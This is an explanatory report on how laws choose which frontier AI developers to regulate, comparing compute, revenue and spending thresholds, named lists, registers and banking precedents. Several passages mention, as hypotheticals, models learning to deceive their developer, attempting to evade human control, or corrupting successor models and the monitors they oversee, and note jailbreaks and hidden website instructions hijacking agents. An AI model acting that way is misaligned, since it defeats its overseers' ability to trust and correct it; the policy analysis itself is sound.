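# Churn among leading AI developers and how rules should choose which firms to regulate

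## What a leading AI developer is and how a law chooses whom to cover

A leading AI developer, or frontier developer, is a company or laboratory whose best general-purpose model is at or near the highest capability of its time. Such a model is called a frontier model. A model is the trained program at the core of a chatbot, a coding assistant or an AI agent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that adapt as the developer exposes the model to data. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are leading developers by almost any measure. Which others belong is debatable, and the membership has changed several times since 2015.

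Governments have begun to write rules specifically for this group. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), counted three US states with frontier safety statutes by August 2026. Congress was considering its own bills, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. Every such rule needs a way to decide whom it covers. Even a rule with sensible duties does little good if it covers the firms that led two years ago instead of those that lead now.

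### Why rules single out a few firms

Few organisations can afford to build a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that it costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms spend that much. Spending has risen steeply since 2023. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The small number of developers helps a regulator with a small staff, because it has few firms to watch and all of them can pay for compliance.

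Capability is the more important reason. Heim and Koessler describe two ways higher capability can lead to greater harm. Many skills can be used for good or harmful purposes, so a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. People also use a better model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that people understand the newest systems least because they are new. They also point out that a single frontier model underlies many products, so a fix to that model reaches all of them.

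Finally, some risks would arise before anyone uses the model. Researchers worry, for example, that a model could acquire a tendency to deceive its developer, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such a tendency would form during training. A bank or hospital that later bought access to the model would have few ways to notice it. Rules on how customers use AI therefore come too late for this kind of danger, and only the developer can act in time. Other dangers, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee, concern the company rather than any particular model.

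Regulating frontier developers is only one part of AI policy. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, warned that discriminatory algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs mostly do not come from the most advanced systems. Rules for frontier developers therefore leave those problems largely unaddressed.

### Measuring who leads

The term "frontier" has no settled definition. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests) is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Toner and Fist noticed that people use the word both for models at the cutting edge and for models above some fixed level of danger.

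The choice between those two meanings affects how the group changes. If the group is the firms at the cutting edge, a firm that stops improving drops out as others advance. If it is every firm whose models have passed a fixed level, it can only grow unless somebody raises the level, because in time even models far behind the leaders will pass it.

Benchmark results are the most direct way to rank developers because they measure what the models can do. But good tests are hard to build, and results are available only once the model exists.

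A second measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with decimal points. Total operations are easy to confuse with operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American law, would take 10,000 such chips about a year.

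What to include in the total is less obvious. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text (pre-training) and then refine it further (post-training). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because post-training usually added around 1% to the total when they wrote. The drafters of the EU's AI Act preferred to count everything that enhances the model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of the budget, with many observers expecting that share to grow. So the gap between the two ways of counting has widened, and the choice between them could decide whether a law covers a model near its threshold.

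The third yardstick is use, meaning how many people or businesses rely on a developer's models. Use tracks the damage a failure could do, but it has little to do with who is technically ahead. It can also be hard to measure, because a company that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people run it.

These yardsticks give different lists. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, listed noteworthy frontier models of March 2025 from eight companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. The research group Epoch AI instead labels a model "frontier" if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The largest known training run in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Yet Anthropic trained most of the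 models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this on 4 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A list based on training compute could rank those models much lower than a list based on test results would.

The qualifier "largest known" is necessary because companies mostly keep these figures secret. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. At the loosest grade, if the estimate is 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27.

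### Names, firms and models

A law's trigger is the condition that determines whether it covers a firm or a model. A legislature can choose from three basic kinds.

A law can use a named list of firms, an entity-based rule or a model-based rule. The names on a list may be written into the statute, chosen by a regulator (as under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers large online platforms) or added as firms sign a voluntary code. An entity-based rule applies to any firm with a certain property, such as revenue or research spending above a set amount. A model-based rule applies once a model has a certain property, usually training compute above a threshold, which the EU's AI Act sets at 10^25 FLOP.

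A hybrid trigger combines a property of the firm with a property of one of its models. According to the National Law Review, California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have both trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million in annual revenue.

When a law combines several criteria, its coverage depends heavily on whether they are joined by "and" or "or". The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or models of similar performance, so a cheap model could have been covered if it performed well enough. The final version dropped the performance test and required both 10^26 FLOP and a training cost above $100 million, which excluded cheaper models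 however much compute they used.

Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds, which are triggers that set a measured quantity against a fixed value. They sort them by what the law measures, and for each kind they cite a precedent from another field:

| What the law measures | Example for AI | Precedent elsewhere | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most 10 staff need not keep certain injury logs | At any time |
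| The cost | Compute or money spent on a model | Clean Air Act permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | As an estimate, before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU duties for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

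Training compute falls under cost in this scheme. A law based on FLOP still counts them separately for each model, so it is a model-based rule.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the measure to the law's purpose by default. A state that wants to spare start-ups should look at headcount or revenue, and one that fears misuse should look at what the models can do. Three practical tests then narrow the choice. The first is whether developers can know early enough that the law applies, since a regulator cannot expect a developer to have handled its training data in a prescribed way if it learns only after release that it is covered. The second is whether experts agree on how to measure the quantity. The third is whether an outsider can check it, since firms that decide for themselves whether a law covers them tend to decide that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New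 York law on AI as an example.

Bommasani and colleagues find faults in every kind of threshold they compare. They advise against generic thresholds on the developer, such as headcount. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, built very influential models, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by headcount, while a headcount rule could cover a large, old industrial company that was only experimenting with AI. They also advise against using training compute alone, because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability and because compute doesn't measure how widely people use a model. They would use it at most as an easy first filter. Tests of dangerous capabilities and measures of impact fit the purpose of safety law better, but too few of the tests are reliable yet, and usage data are often missing.

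The warning about developer thresholds concerns only customary measures of business size that ignore the specifics of AI. A few weeks later, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed a measure specific to AI, a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on the research and development of advanced general-purpose models. This would exclude a large industrial company with an AI pilot project, but it might miss a small company that develops an outstanding model.

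### Three ways to fail

A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses firms the rule was meant to cover, and over-inclusive when it catches others. Some error of both kinds is unavoidable because the trigger measures only a proxy for what the law is meant to address. LawAI calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and each additional layer can take the measure further from its purpose. The remaining failure is delay, when a trigger that once fit no longer does because the industry has changed and the law has not been updated.

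Suppose a laboratory opens in January with $400 million from investors and nothing to sell. By October it has one model, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that matches the best in the world on general tests. A list of firms written the year before would not include it. It has no revenue, so a revenue threshold would not cover it, and its budget is well below a $1 billion spending threshold. A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it, but one of 10^26 would not. Most of the triggers described so far would miss this laboratory, although they are meant to cover developers like it.

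The legislature could respond by lowering its compute threshold to 10^25 and dropping every other condition, which would bring the laboratory under the law. But chips get cheaper, and a few years later a university or mid-sized company can train an unremarkable model above the same threshold and must meet duties designed for the leaders. Regulators would then be spending scarce expertise on the wrong developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that people differ over whether it is worse to cover too many developers or too few. One remedy they discuss is to let technically expert officials grant quick exemptions, which makes a broad trigger more tolerable but requires a regulator with such officials.

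Correcting a trigger also takes time. A US agency that wants to change a definition must ordinarily publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and issue a final rule. LawAI estimates that this takes several months to several years. White House review typically adds months for important rules, and amending a statute is generally even harder. By the time a new definition took effect, the hypothetical laboratory might have become the leader, sold itself to a larger firm or fallen behind.

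In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could perform each second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in LawAI's judgement, "ineffective at best". Bommasani and colleagues sensibly conclude that a law on AI should let officials replace the metric as well as adjust the number.

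How much delay matters depends on how quickly the leaders change, and opinions differ on how quickly that is. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the companies at the frontier to change "far less quickly" than their models, so that a trigger tied to the company would seldom need revision. They don't support this forecast with a count of the companies that have entered or left the group. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, warning that new developers can enter at any time, even when the set of companies looks stable. A legislature can keep up by amending a list of names if the leaders change once or twice a decade, but if they change every year, even an agency with full authority to revise its definitions may be too slow.

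## The case for naming the regulated firms

Banking regulators have worked from a list of named firms since 2011, and some proposals for AI would let an official name developers individually. A list goes out of date as soon as a new leader appears, so how well it keeps up with a fast-changing industry depends on who writes it and how often they revise it.

### Three ways to name a firm

A legislature can name the regulated firms in the statute, and then only the legislature can change the list. Congress did this in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lists some twenty local telephone companies that AT&T owned before its break-up. The Act barred them from selling long-distance service in their home regions until they opened their networks to competitors.

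Alternatively, the statute sets criteria and a regulator designates the firms that meet them, usually with written reasons and a right of appeal. The EU names gatekeepers this way under the Digital Markets Act. Its AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer trained it with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Firms can also sign up voluntarily, as seven companies did at the White House in 2023 and a partly different group did in 2026. Signing is quick because it needs no statute or formal finding, but it leaves out any firm that refuses. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, although the AI Act still applied to it.

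Almost nobody wants Congress to write AI developers' names into law. Designation has more support, usually combined with a threshold. The bill in Congress closest to a designation system for AI is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the US House by Nathaniel Moran of Texas. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the developers and models that could pose significant risks. Designated developers would then have seven days to report incidents such as the theft of a model or a model's attempt to evade human control. The bill sets no schedule for revising the list. It has been with a House committee since June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9477 (119th)* (2026).

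In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, the lawyer Mark Thomas (2026) proposes designation as a backstop to a compute threshold. He would create an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Membership would be compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and the supervising agency could also designate entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules".

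### What a list of names offers

The simplest advantage is certainty about who is bound. Developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. With a published list, the company's staff, its customers and the regulator all know whether it is covered. The list doesn't settle how the company should comply, however. Wills concedes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that a supervisor with wide discretion can leave firms unsure what it expects of them.

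Supporters of close supervision also want a lasting relationship between the regulator and each firm. In Wills's proposal, officials would review internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings, and could delay a release if they found a serious risk. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* explains why this needs a short list of firms. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, so that each team could learn how its company worked. The essay counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier.

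At the Federal Reserve's ratio, those companies would need between 45 and 120 supervisors. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so salaries for even the larger team would total about $120 million, which industry fees could easily cover. Twenty companies would need 300 to 400 supervisors, and a government would struggle to recruit that many experts. The essay therefore suggests tiers of supervision if cheaper training brings many more developers to the frontier.

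These are good arguments for regulating few firms, but a threshold could also produce a short list, without anyone having to choose names. Wills would have the law forbid training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's, but it covers any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

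The advantage that depends most on naming firms is that officials can use their judgement. A developer might stay just below a compute limit, divide its spending among companies that the law does not treat as one, or simply find a much cheaper way to train an excellent model. An official with the power to designate firms can respond to what the model does without waiting for a new threshold. Wills also warns that officials may use this freedom arbitrarily or with bias.

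### Fifteen years of listed banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, publishes a list each November of global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world economy. International standard-setters score large banks on 13 indicators in five categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and how easily other banks could replace their services. Banks above a cut-off score go on the list, and supervisors can use judgement in exceptional cases. Listed banks must hold more capital and plan for their own failure.

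The first list, in 2011, had 29 names. The FSB has revised it 15 times since, and the names changed in eight of those revisions:

| Year | Entered | Left | Banks on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | BBVA, Standard Chartered | Commerzbank, Dexia, Lloyds | 28 |
| 2013 | ICBC | None | 29 |
| 2014 | Agricultural Bank of China | None | 30 |
| 2015 | China Construction Bank | BBVA | 30 |
| 2017 | Royal Bank of Canada | BPCE | 30 |
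| 2018 | BPCE | Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland | 29 |
| 2019 | Toronto-Dominion | None | 30 |
| 2023 | Bank of Communications | Credit Suisse, UniCredit | 29 |

That makes nine entries and nine exits in 15 years, or 0.6 a year in each direction. Seven of the original 29 banks, about a quarter, are missing from the 2026 list. Membership last changed in 2023. The 2026 list has the same banks as the year before, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). The FSB moved BNP Paribas into a higher band, which carries a larger capital requirement, and the Japanese bank MUFG into a lower one. Regulators can therefore change a listed firm's requirements without changing the list.

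The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) mostly uses data from the end of 2024, but any resulting increase in a bank's capital requirement takes effect two years later, in January 2027. An AI list on the same schedule would impose new duties in January 2027 on the companies that led at the end of 2024.

This delay matters little in banking because the largest banks rarely rise or fall within two years. Smaller banks can change faster. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled its assets between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. When it collapsed in March 2023, US authorities invoked an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors. It had never been on the FSB's list, which is based on global importance and gives little weight to a fast-growing bank in one country. The comparison is discouraging for AI because a frontier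 rule has to cover fast-growing newcomers in particular.

### Four designations that did not last

The United States has also tried designation for financial companies that are not banks. Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, after the financial crisis. The council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs, could place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress might threaten the country's financial stability. It screened companies by size and a few other measures, then examined the candidates one at a time. A designation needed the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the chair. The council designated four companies, and all four had escaped by the end of 2018:

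| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council withdrew the designation after the company sold much of its business |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council voted to withdraw it |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council voted to withdraw it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck it down |

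GE Capital's departure is arguably a success. General Electric cut the subsidiary's assets by more than half, and the council concluded that the company no longer posed the same danger. The insurers AIG and Prudential left after the Trump administration took office in 2017 and the council's leadership changed.

MetLife, another insurer, challenged its designation in court. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the council had ignored its own published guidance, which required it to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress before considering how that distress would affect others. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in January 2018. An AI regulator that designates firms case by case should expect the same scrutiny, especially if it uses its judgement to cover a firm below its usual threshold.

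The council was also slow. It made its first designations three years after Congress created it. MetLife disclosed in July 2013 that it had reached the final stage of review, and the council took another 17 months to designate it. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

The council still has the power to designate companies, but its list is empty. It has designated none in over a decade and has proposed guidance that would make future designations harder, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports. The FSB's list has survived partly because a public formula produces a new list every year without a political decision about each bank. The comparison is imperfect because the FSB lists companies that already had bank supervisors, whereas designation gave insurers an unfamiliar supervisor they didn't want. Even so,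 a case-by-case power can fall out of use when a new government dislikes it.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or an easily identifiable group without a trial. The English Parliament used such laws against political enemies, sometimes to have them executed. A law that names the companies it regulates singles them out and involves no trial, so the dispute is usually about whether the law punishes them.

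To decide whether a law is a punishment, courts ask whether its burden resembles historical punishments such as imprisonment, confiscation or exclusion from a profession, whether the law reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a congressional committee considered subversive. In 1977 it upheld a law that put Richard Nixon's presidential papers in government custody, even though the law named him. The Court accepted that he was a "legitimate class of one", because no other president's papers were then in danger of destruction.

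The Telecommunications Act is the nearest precedent for a regulatory statute that names American firms. A Texas judge struck down its restrictions on the listed telephone companies as a bill of attainder in late 1997. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1998, reasoning that Congress was trying to protect competition. In 2002, however, another appeals court struck down a New York law that barred the utility Consolidated Edison from charging customers for the cost of an outage at its nuclear plant, because it saw the law as punishment for past conduct.

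Congress has named foreign companies more often, and the courts have allowed it. In 2017 it banned the software of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, from federal systems. Kaspersky sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2018, finding that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian intrusion. A 2018 law restricted federal purchases of equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies. A federal judge in Texas rejected Huawei's attainder claim in 2020, noting that the company remained free to sell to everyone else.

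The 2024 law on TikTok went further because it affected a consumer business with well over 100 million American users. It required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected ByteDance's attainder claim that December. It found that Congress wanted to prevent the Chinese government from collecting Americans' data and manipulating what they saw, and that a sale would let the app continue. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it considered only the free-speech question and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

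The statute names ByteDance and TikTok, so it bound them at once. The President can add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary after public notice and a report to Congress. A frontier AI law could copy this structure by naming the obvious companies immediately and letting a regulator add later entrants.

These cases suggest that Congress could impose safety duties on a list of AI developers, provided that the law aimed to prevent future harm and did not blame any of them for past conduct. But the rulings on Kaspersky, Huawei and ByteDance offer only limited support, because they concerned ties to rival governments, an argument that would be weak against OpenAI or Anthropic. State legislatures face a separate obstacle. California's constitution, for instance, invalidates a special statute wherever a general one could serve the same purpose, and a statute that set a threshold would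 be an obvious general alternative.

Even a lawful list of firms could be a bad one. The telephone companies that Congress named all came from the 1984 break-up of AT&T, and the statute also covered their successors, so Congress never had to add a name. New AI developers can appear, so a list of them could become incomplete.

### Whether listed firms would control the list

Regulation can protect established companies from competition, which is what scholars first meant by "regulatory capture." A listed AI developer might lobby to get off the list, or to have a rival added, which would raise the rival's compliance costs. In a self-regulating body like the one Thomas proposes, it might prefer to keep a rival off, because members also vote on the rules. Thomas acknowledges that incumbents would have an incentive to set the boundary in their favor.

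Thomas's remedy is to give the government supervisor, not the industry body, control of the threshold. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones on the body's board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors so that no company owned a seat. Thomas also wants the criteria to cover start-ups that develop new models, arguing that they need a voice and that membership costs little compared with training. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules without a vote.

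There is little direct evidence yet about how AI companies would behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework describes how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than it defines thresholds. OpenAI may simply have left a hard technical question to the government. But a company that details the protection it wants and leaves coverage vague can still argue later about which firms the law should cover. The record of the four American financial companies points to lobbying and litigation to get off the list, with no sign that they tried to put competitors on it.

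A firm's influence over its regulator can also grow after the firm is listed. Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook, or hope to work there. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* borrows several remedies from banking, including moving supervisors between firms at least every five years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw, and examining the same issue at several firms together. These remedies address leniency towards listed firms, but catching a firm that the regulator has failed to list requires a threshold or a regular search for entrants.

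### Intervention without published criteria

A government can also treat firms individually without a list. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic that led it to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. According to Claims Journal (2026), both companies objected that the measures were excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Thomas reports that the government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

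ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The two cases are good evidence that the criteria were unclear, but weak evidence that this happened regularly. Officials identified safety issues in both cases, but the companies had no published standard for checking their next release, and competitors could not tell whether they would be treated the same way.

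The government acted without a power to name firms, so withholding that power would not have protected either company. Supporters of formal designation argue that a statute could impose criteria and court review on decisions that officials now make informally. Claims Journal reported that a plan for a FINRA-style regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, would offer the leading laboratories "more certainty" than they had at the time.

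The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is an example of such limits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill has a single process for restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. ARI would set a shorter limit of 72 hours unless the government asked a court for an extension.

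The bill makes this route exclusive only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials might still invoke export controls for a different reason. The law has to specify both the firms and the grounds for stopping their models, because certainty about which firms are on a list would help little if the grounds remained vague.

### A register that developers must enter themselves

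A register shifts the work of keeping a list current from the regulator to the developers. The law sets a trigger, and any developer that meets it must register, so the regulator does not have to find new firms. Firms that have left the business can drop off the register when they miss a filing deadline.

New York has adopted a version of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act, a frontier safety statute, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must also pay a proportionate share of the administrative cost, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This gives registered firms a reason to report a competitor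 that hasn't filed, since its contribution would reduce theirs. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership or other important information changes.

The register in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill, would be public and would update faster than the bank list. Developers would count as large if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and met revenue and spending tests. The tests would use a rolling 36-month period and apply again on the first day of each month. Once the law had been in force for a year, a newly qualifying developer would have 90 days to publish its safety framework, while banks have 14 months after the list is published before a higher capital requirement applies.

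A register of regulated firms depends on sound criteria for listing them and on staff to check it. The FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, so officials could remove small developers as costs changed but could not add an efficient developer that fell below the thresholds. The regulator would also need staff to notice firms missing from the register. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the bill, faults it on staffing.

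Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes a register of models in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). Developers would record each model's training compute, data sources, safety tests and known risks. These details would stay confidential, because the register is meant to help the government understand new models. Commercial buyers would do some of the checking, since they would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking their right to work. The requirement would also cover foreign developers who want American customers. The government could stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. However, buyers could not detect a model that a developer used only inside its own company.

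The trigger would still decide which firms appear on a register. The start-up from the earlier example, which has no revenue but has a world-class model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be absent from both the New York register and the FRONTIER Act's. Hadfield and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that registration should begin just above the size of GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That threshold would have included the start-up. A regulator with the power to designate firms could include it too, but only if somebody there had noticed the company and could defend the decision in court.

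## The case for thresholds on a firm's revenue or research spending

A register of firms and a power to designate firms both need a test for which firms they cover. An entity-based rule bases that test on figures in the company's accounts, usually its revenue or its spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest case for such a rule in a paper that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and it doesn't represent government policy.

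Their paper proposes that a property of the firm should decide whom the law covers, and that the duties should concern everything the firm does that creates risk, not only its models. A legislature could adopt either proposal without the other.

### Dangers that no single model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with dangers that arise from how a company runs itself, which rules on how it handles its models would not cover. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet new employees, one of whom then sabotages its safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures. A legislature could try to regulate dangerous training methods directly, but it would first have to describe them, and the description might help a rival.

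Some dangers come from combinations of models. Developers increasingly split a task among many small models that work in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of these are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might look acceptable alone, but one company holding both creates a danger, and how great that danger is depends on how well the company keeps them apart.

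A company can also create risk by using a model privately. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends on the firm's strategy, staff and other models as well as on the model itself. Because developers use existing models to build and monitor later ones, a model that works against its developer's intentions could corrupt its successors or the security systems it monitors.

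These examples are hypothetical, but they make a good case for duties that cover the whole company. They do less to support a threshold on revenue or spending, because a statute could regulate hiring and security at every company that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that this design would bring many of the same benefits and call it a sensible intermediate step.

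Proponents of a revenue or research spending threshold argue that nobody has found a good model property to use instead. They think training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. A law could cover any developer whose model shows dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive people, but experts disagree about how to measure such tendencies. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring it under the law. That would be especially harmful while the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

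They also oppose regulating AI mainly through rules on how customers use it. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required developers, distributors and many corporate users to write risk plans for AI systems that could affect people's access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that the bill defined the decisions it covered so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

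### When a model counts as new

Disclosure rules for models usually apply when a developer releases a new one, so the law must define "new". Developers often fine-tune an existing model, combine several models or add software around one. Counting every small change as a new model would require constant reporting, but counting only certain technical changes could miss an important one, because researchers don't yet know which changes create the most danger.

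Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report on a schedule instead. Each report would state whether the company had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or running, and how it had tested for them. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm. The same duties would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product feature.

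They apply the same idea to model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. A developer would need a current spec covering every model it offered to the public, but it could write one for all of them or several.

Under this approach, a company and its regulator could still disagree about what counts as a major capability. But that is a more useful argument than one about version numbers, because the answer matters for safety.

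### The comparison with banks and insurers

American law regulates many banks and insurers as institutions, with requirements that vary by size, but it regulates medicines mostly one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan trace this difference to how products change and where their risks come from. A drug takes years to develop, through a process that changes little from year to year. Once the drug has shipped, its manufacturer can rarely do anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its controls can make a safe product risky overnight.

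Supporters of these thresholds argue that AI developers resemble banks. Developers change their systems constantly, and attackers keep finding new ways to defeat the safeguards. Users write prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and websites can carry hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent. If hundreds of millions of people use a system, its failure could also spread through the economy, as a large bank's can.

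Medicine is regulated mainly by product and finance mainly by firm, but drug regulators also inspect factories, and financial regulators also write rules for particular products such as mortgages. Banking shows that lawmakers have to keep a firm-level threshold in the right place. After the 2008 crisis, Congress applied stricter federal standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, after lobbying by mid-sized banks, it raised the threshold for applying them automatically to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion a few months before it collapsed, so it was clearly below the new threshold and under lighter rules.

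### A threshold of $1 billion in research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory language for a spending trigger. It would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.

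The definition would probably exclude a drug company whose models only predict protein shapes. It would also exclude a retailer that spends heavily on other companies' chatbots, because the retailer trains no models. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording as an illustration and suggest variations, such as choosing another amount, counting only spending on computing, or accepting either of two measures.

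The word "plans" lets the rule cover a firm sooner. Suppose a start-up raises $3 billion in June 2027 and budgets $1.2 billion for research by December. A test based only on the previous year's spending would not cover it until January 2028, but the sample text would cover it as soon as it adopted the budget. But a regulator can't easily see a private company's plans. If the start-up budgeted $950 million and then spent $1.1 billion, the rule would cover it the following January.

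Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a threshold would seldom need revision, since they expect the leading companies to change far less quickly than the models. They add that legislators without technical training can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models.

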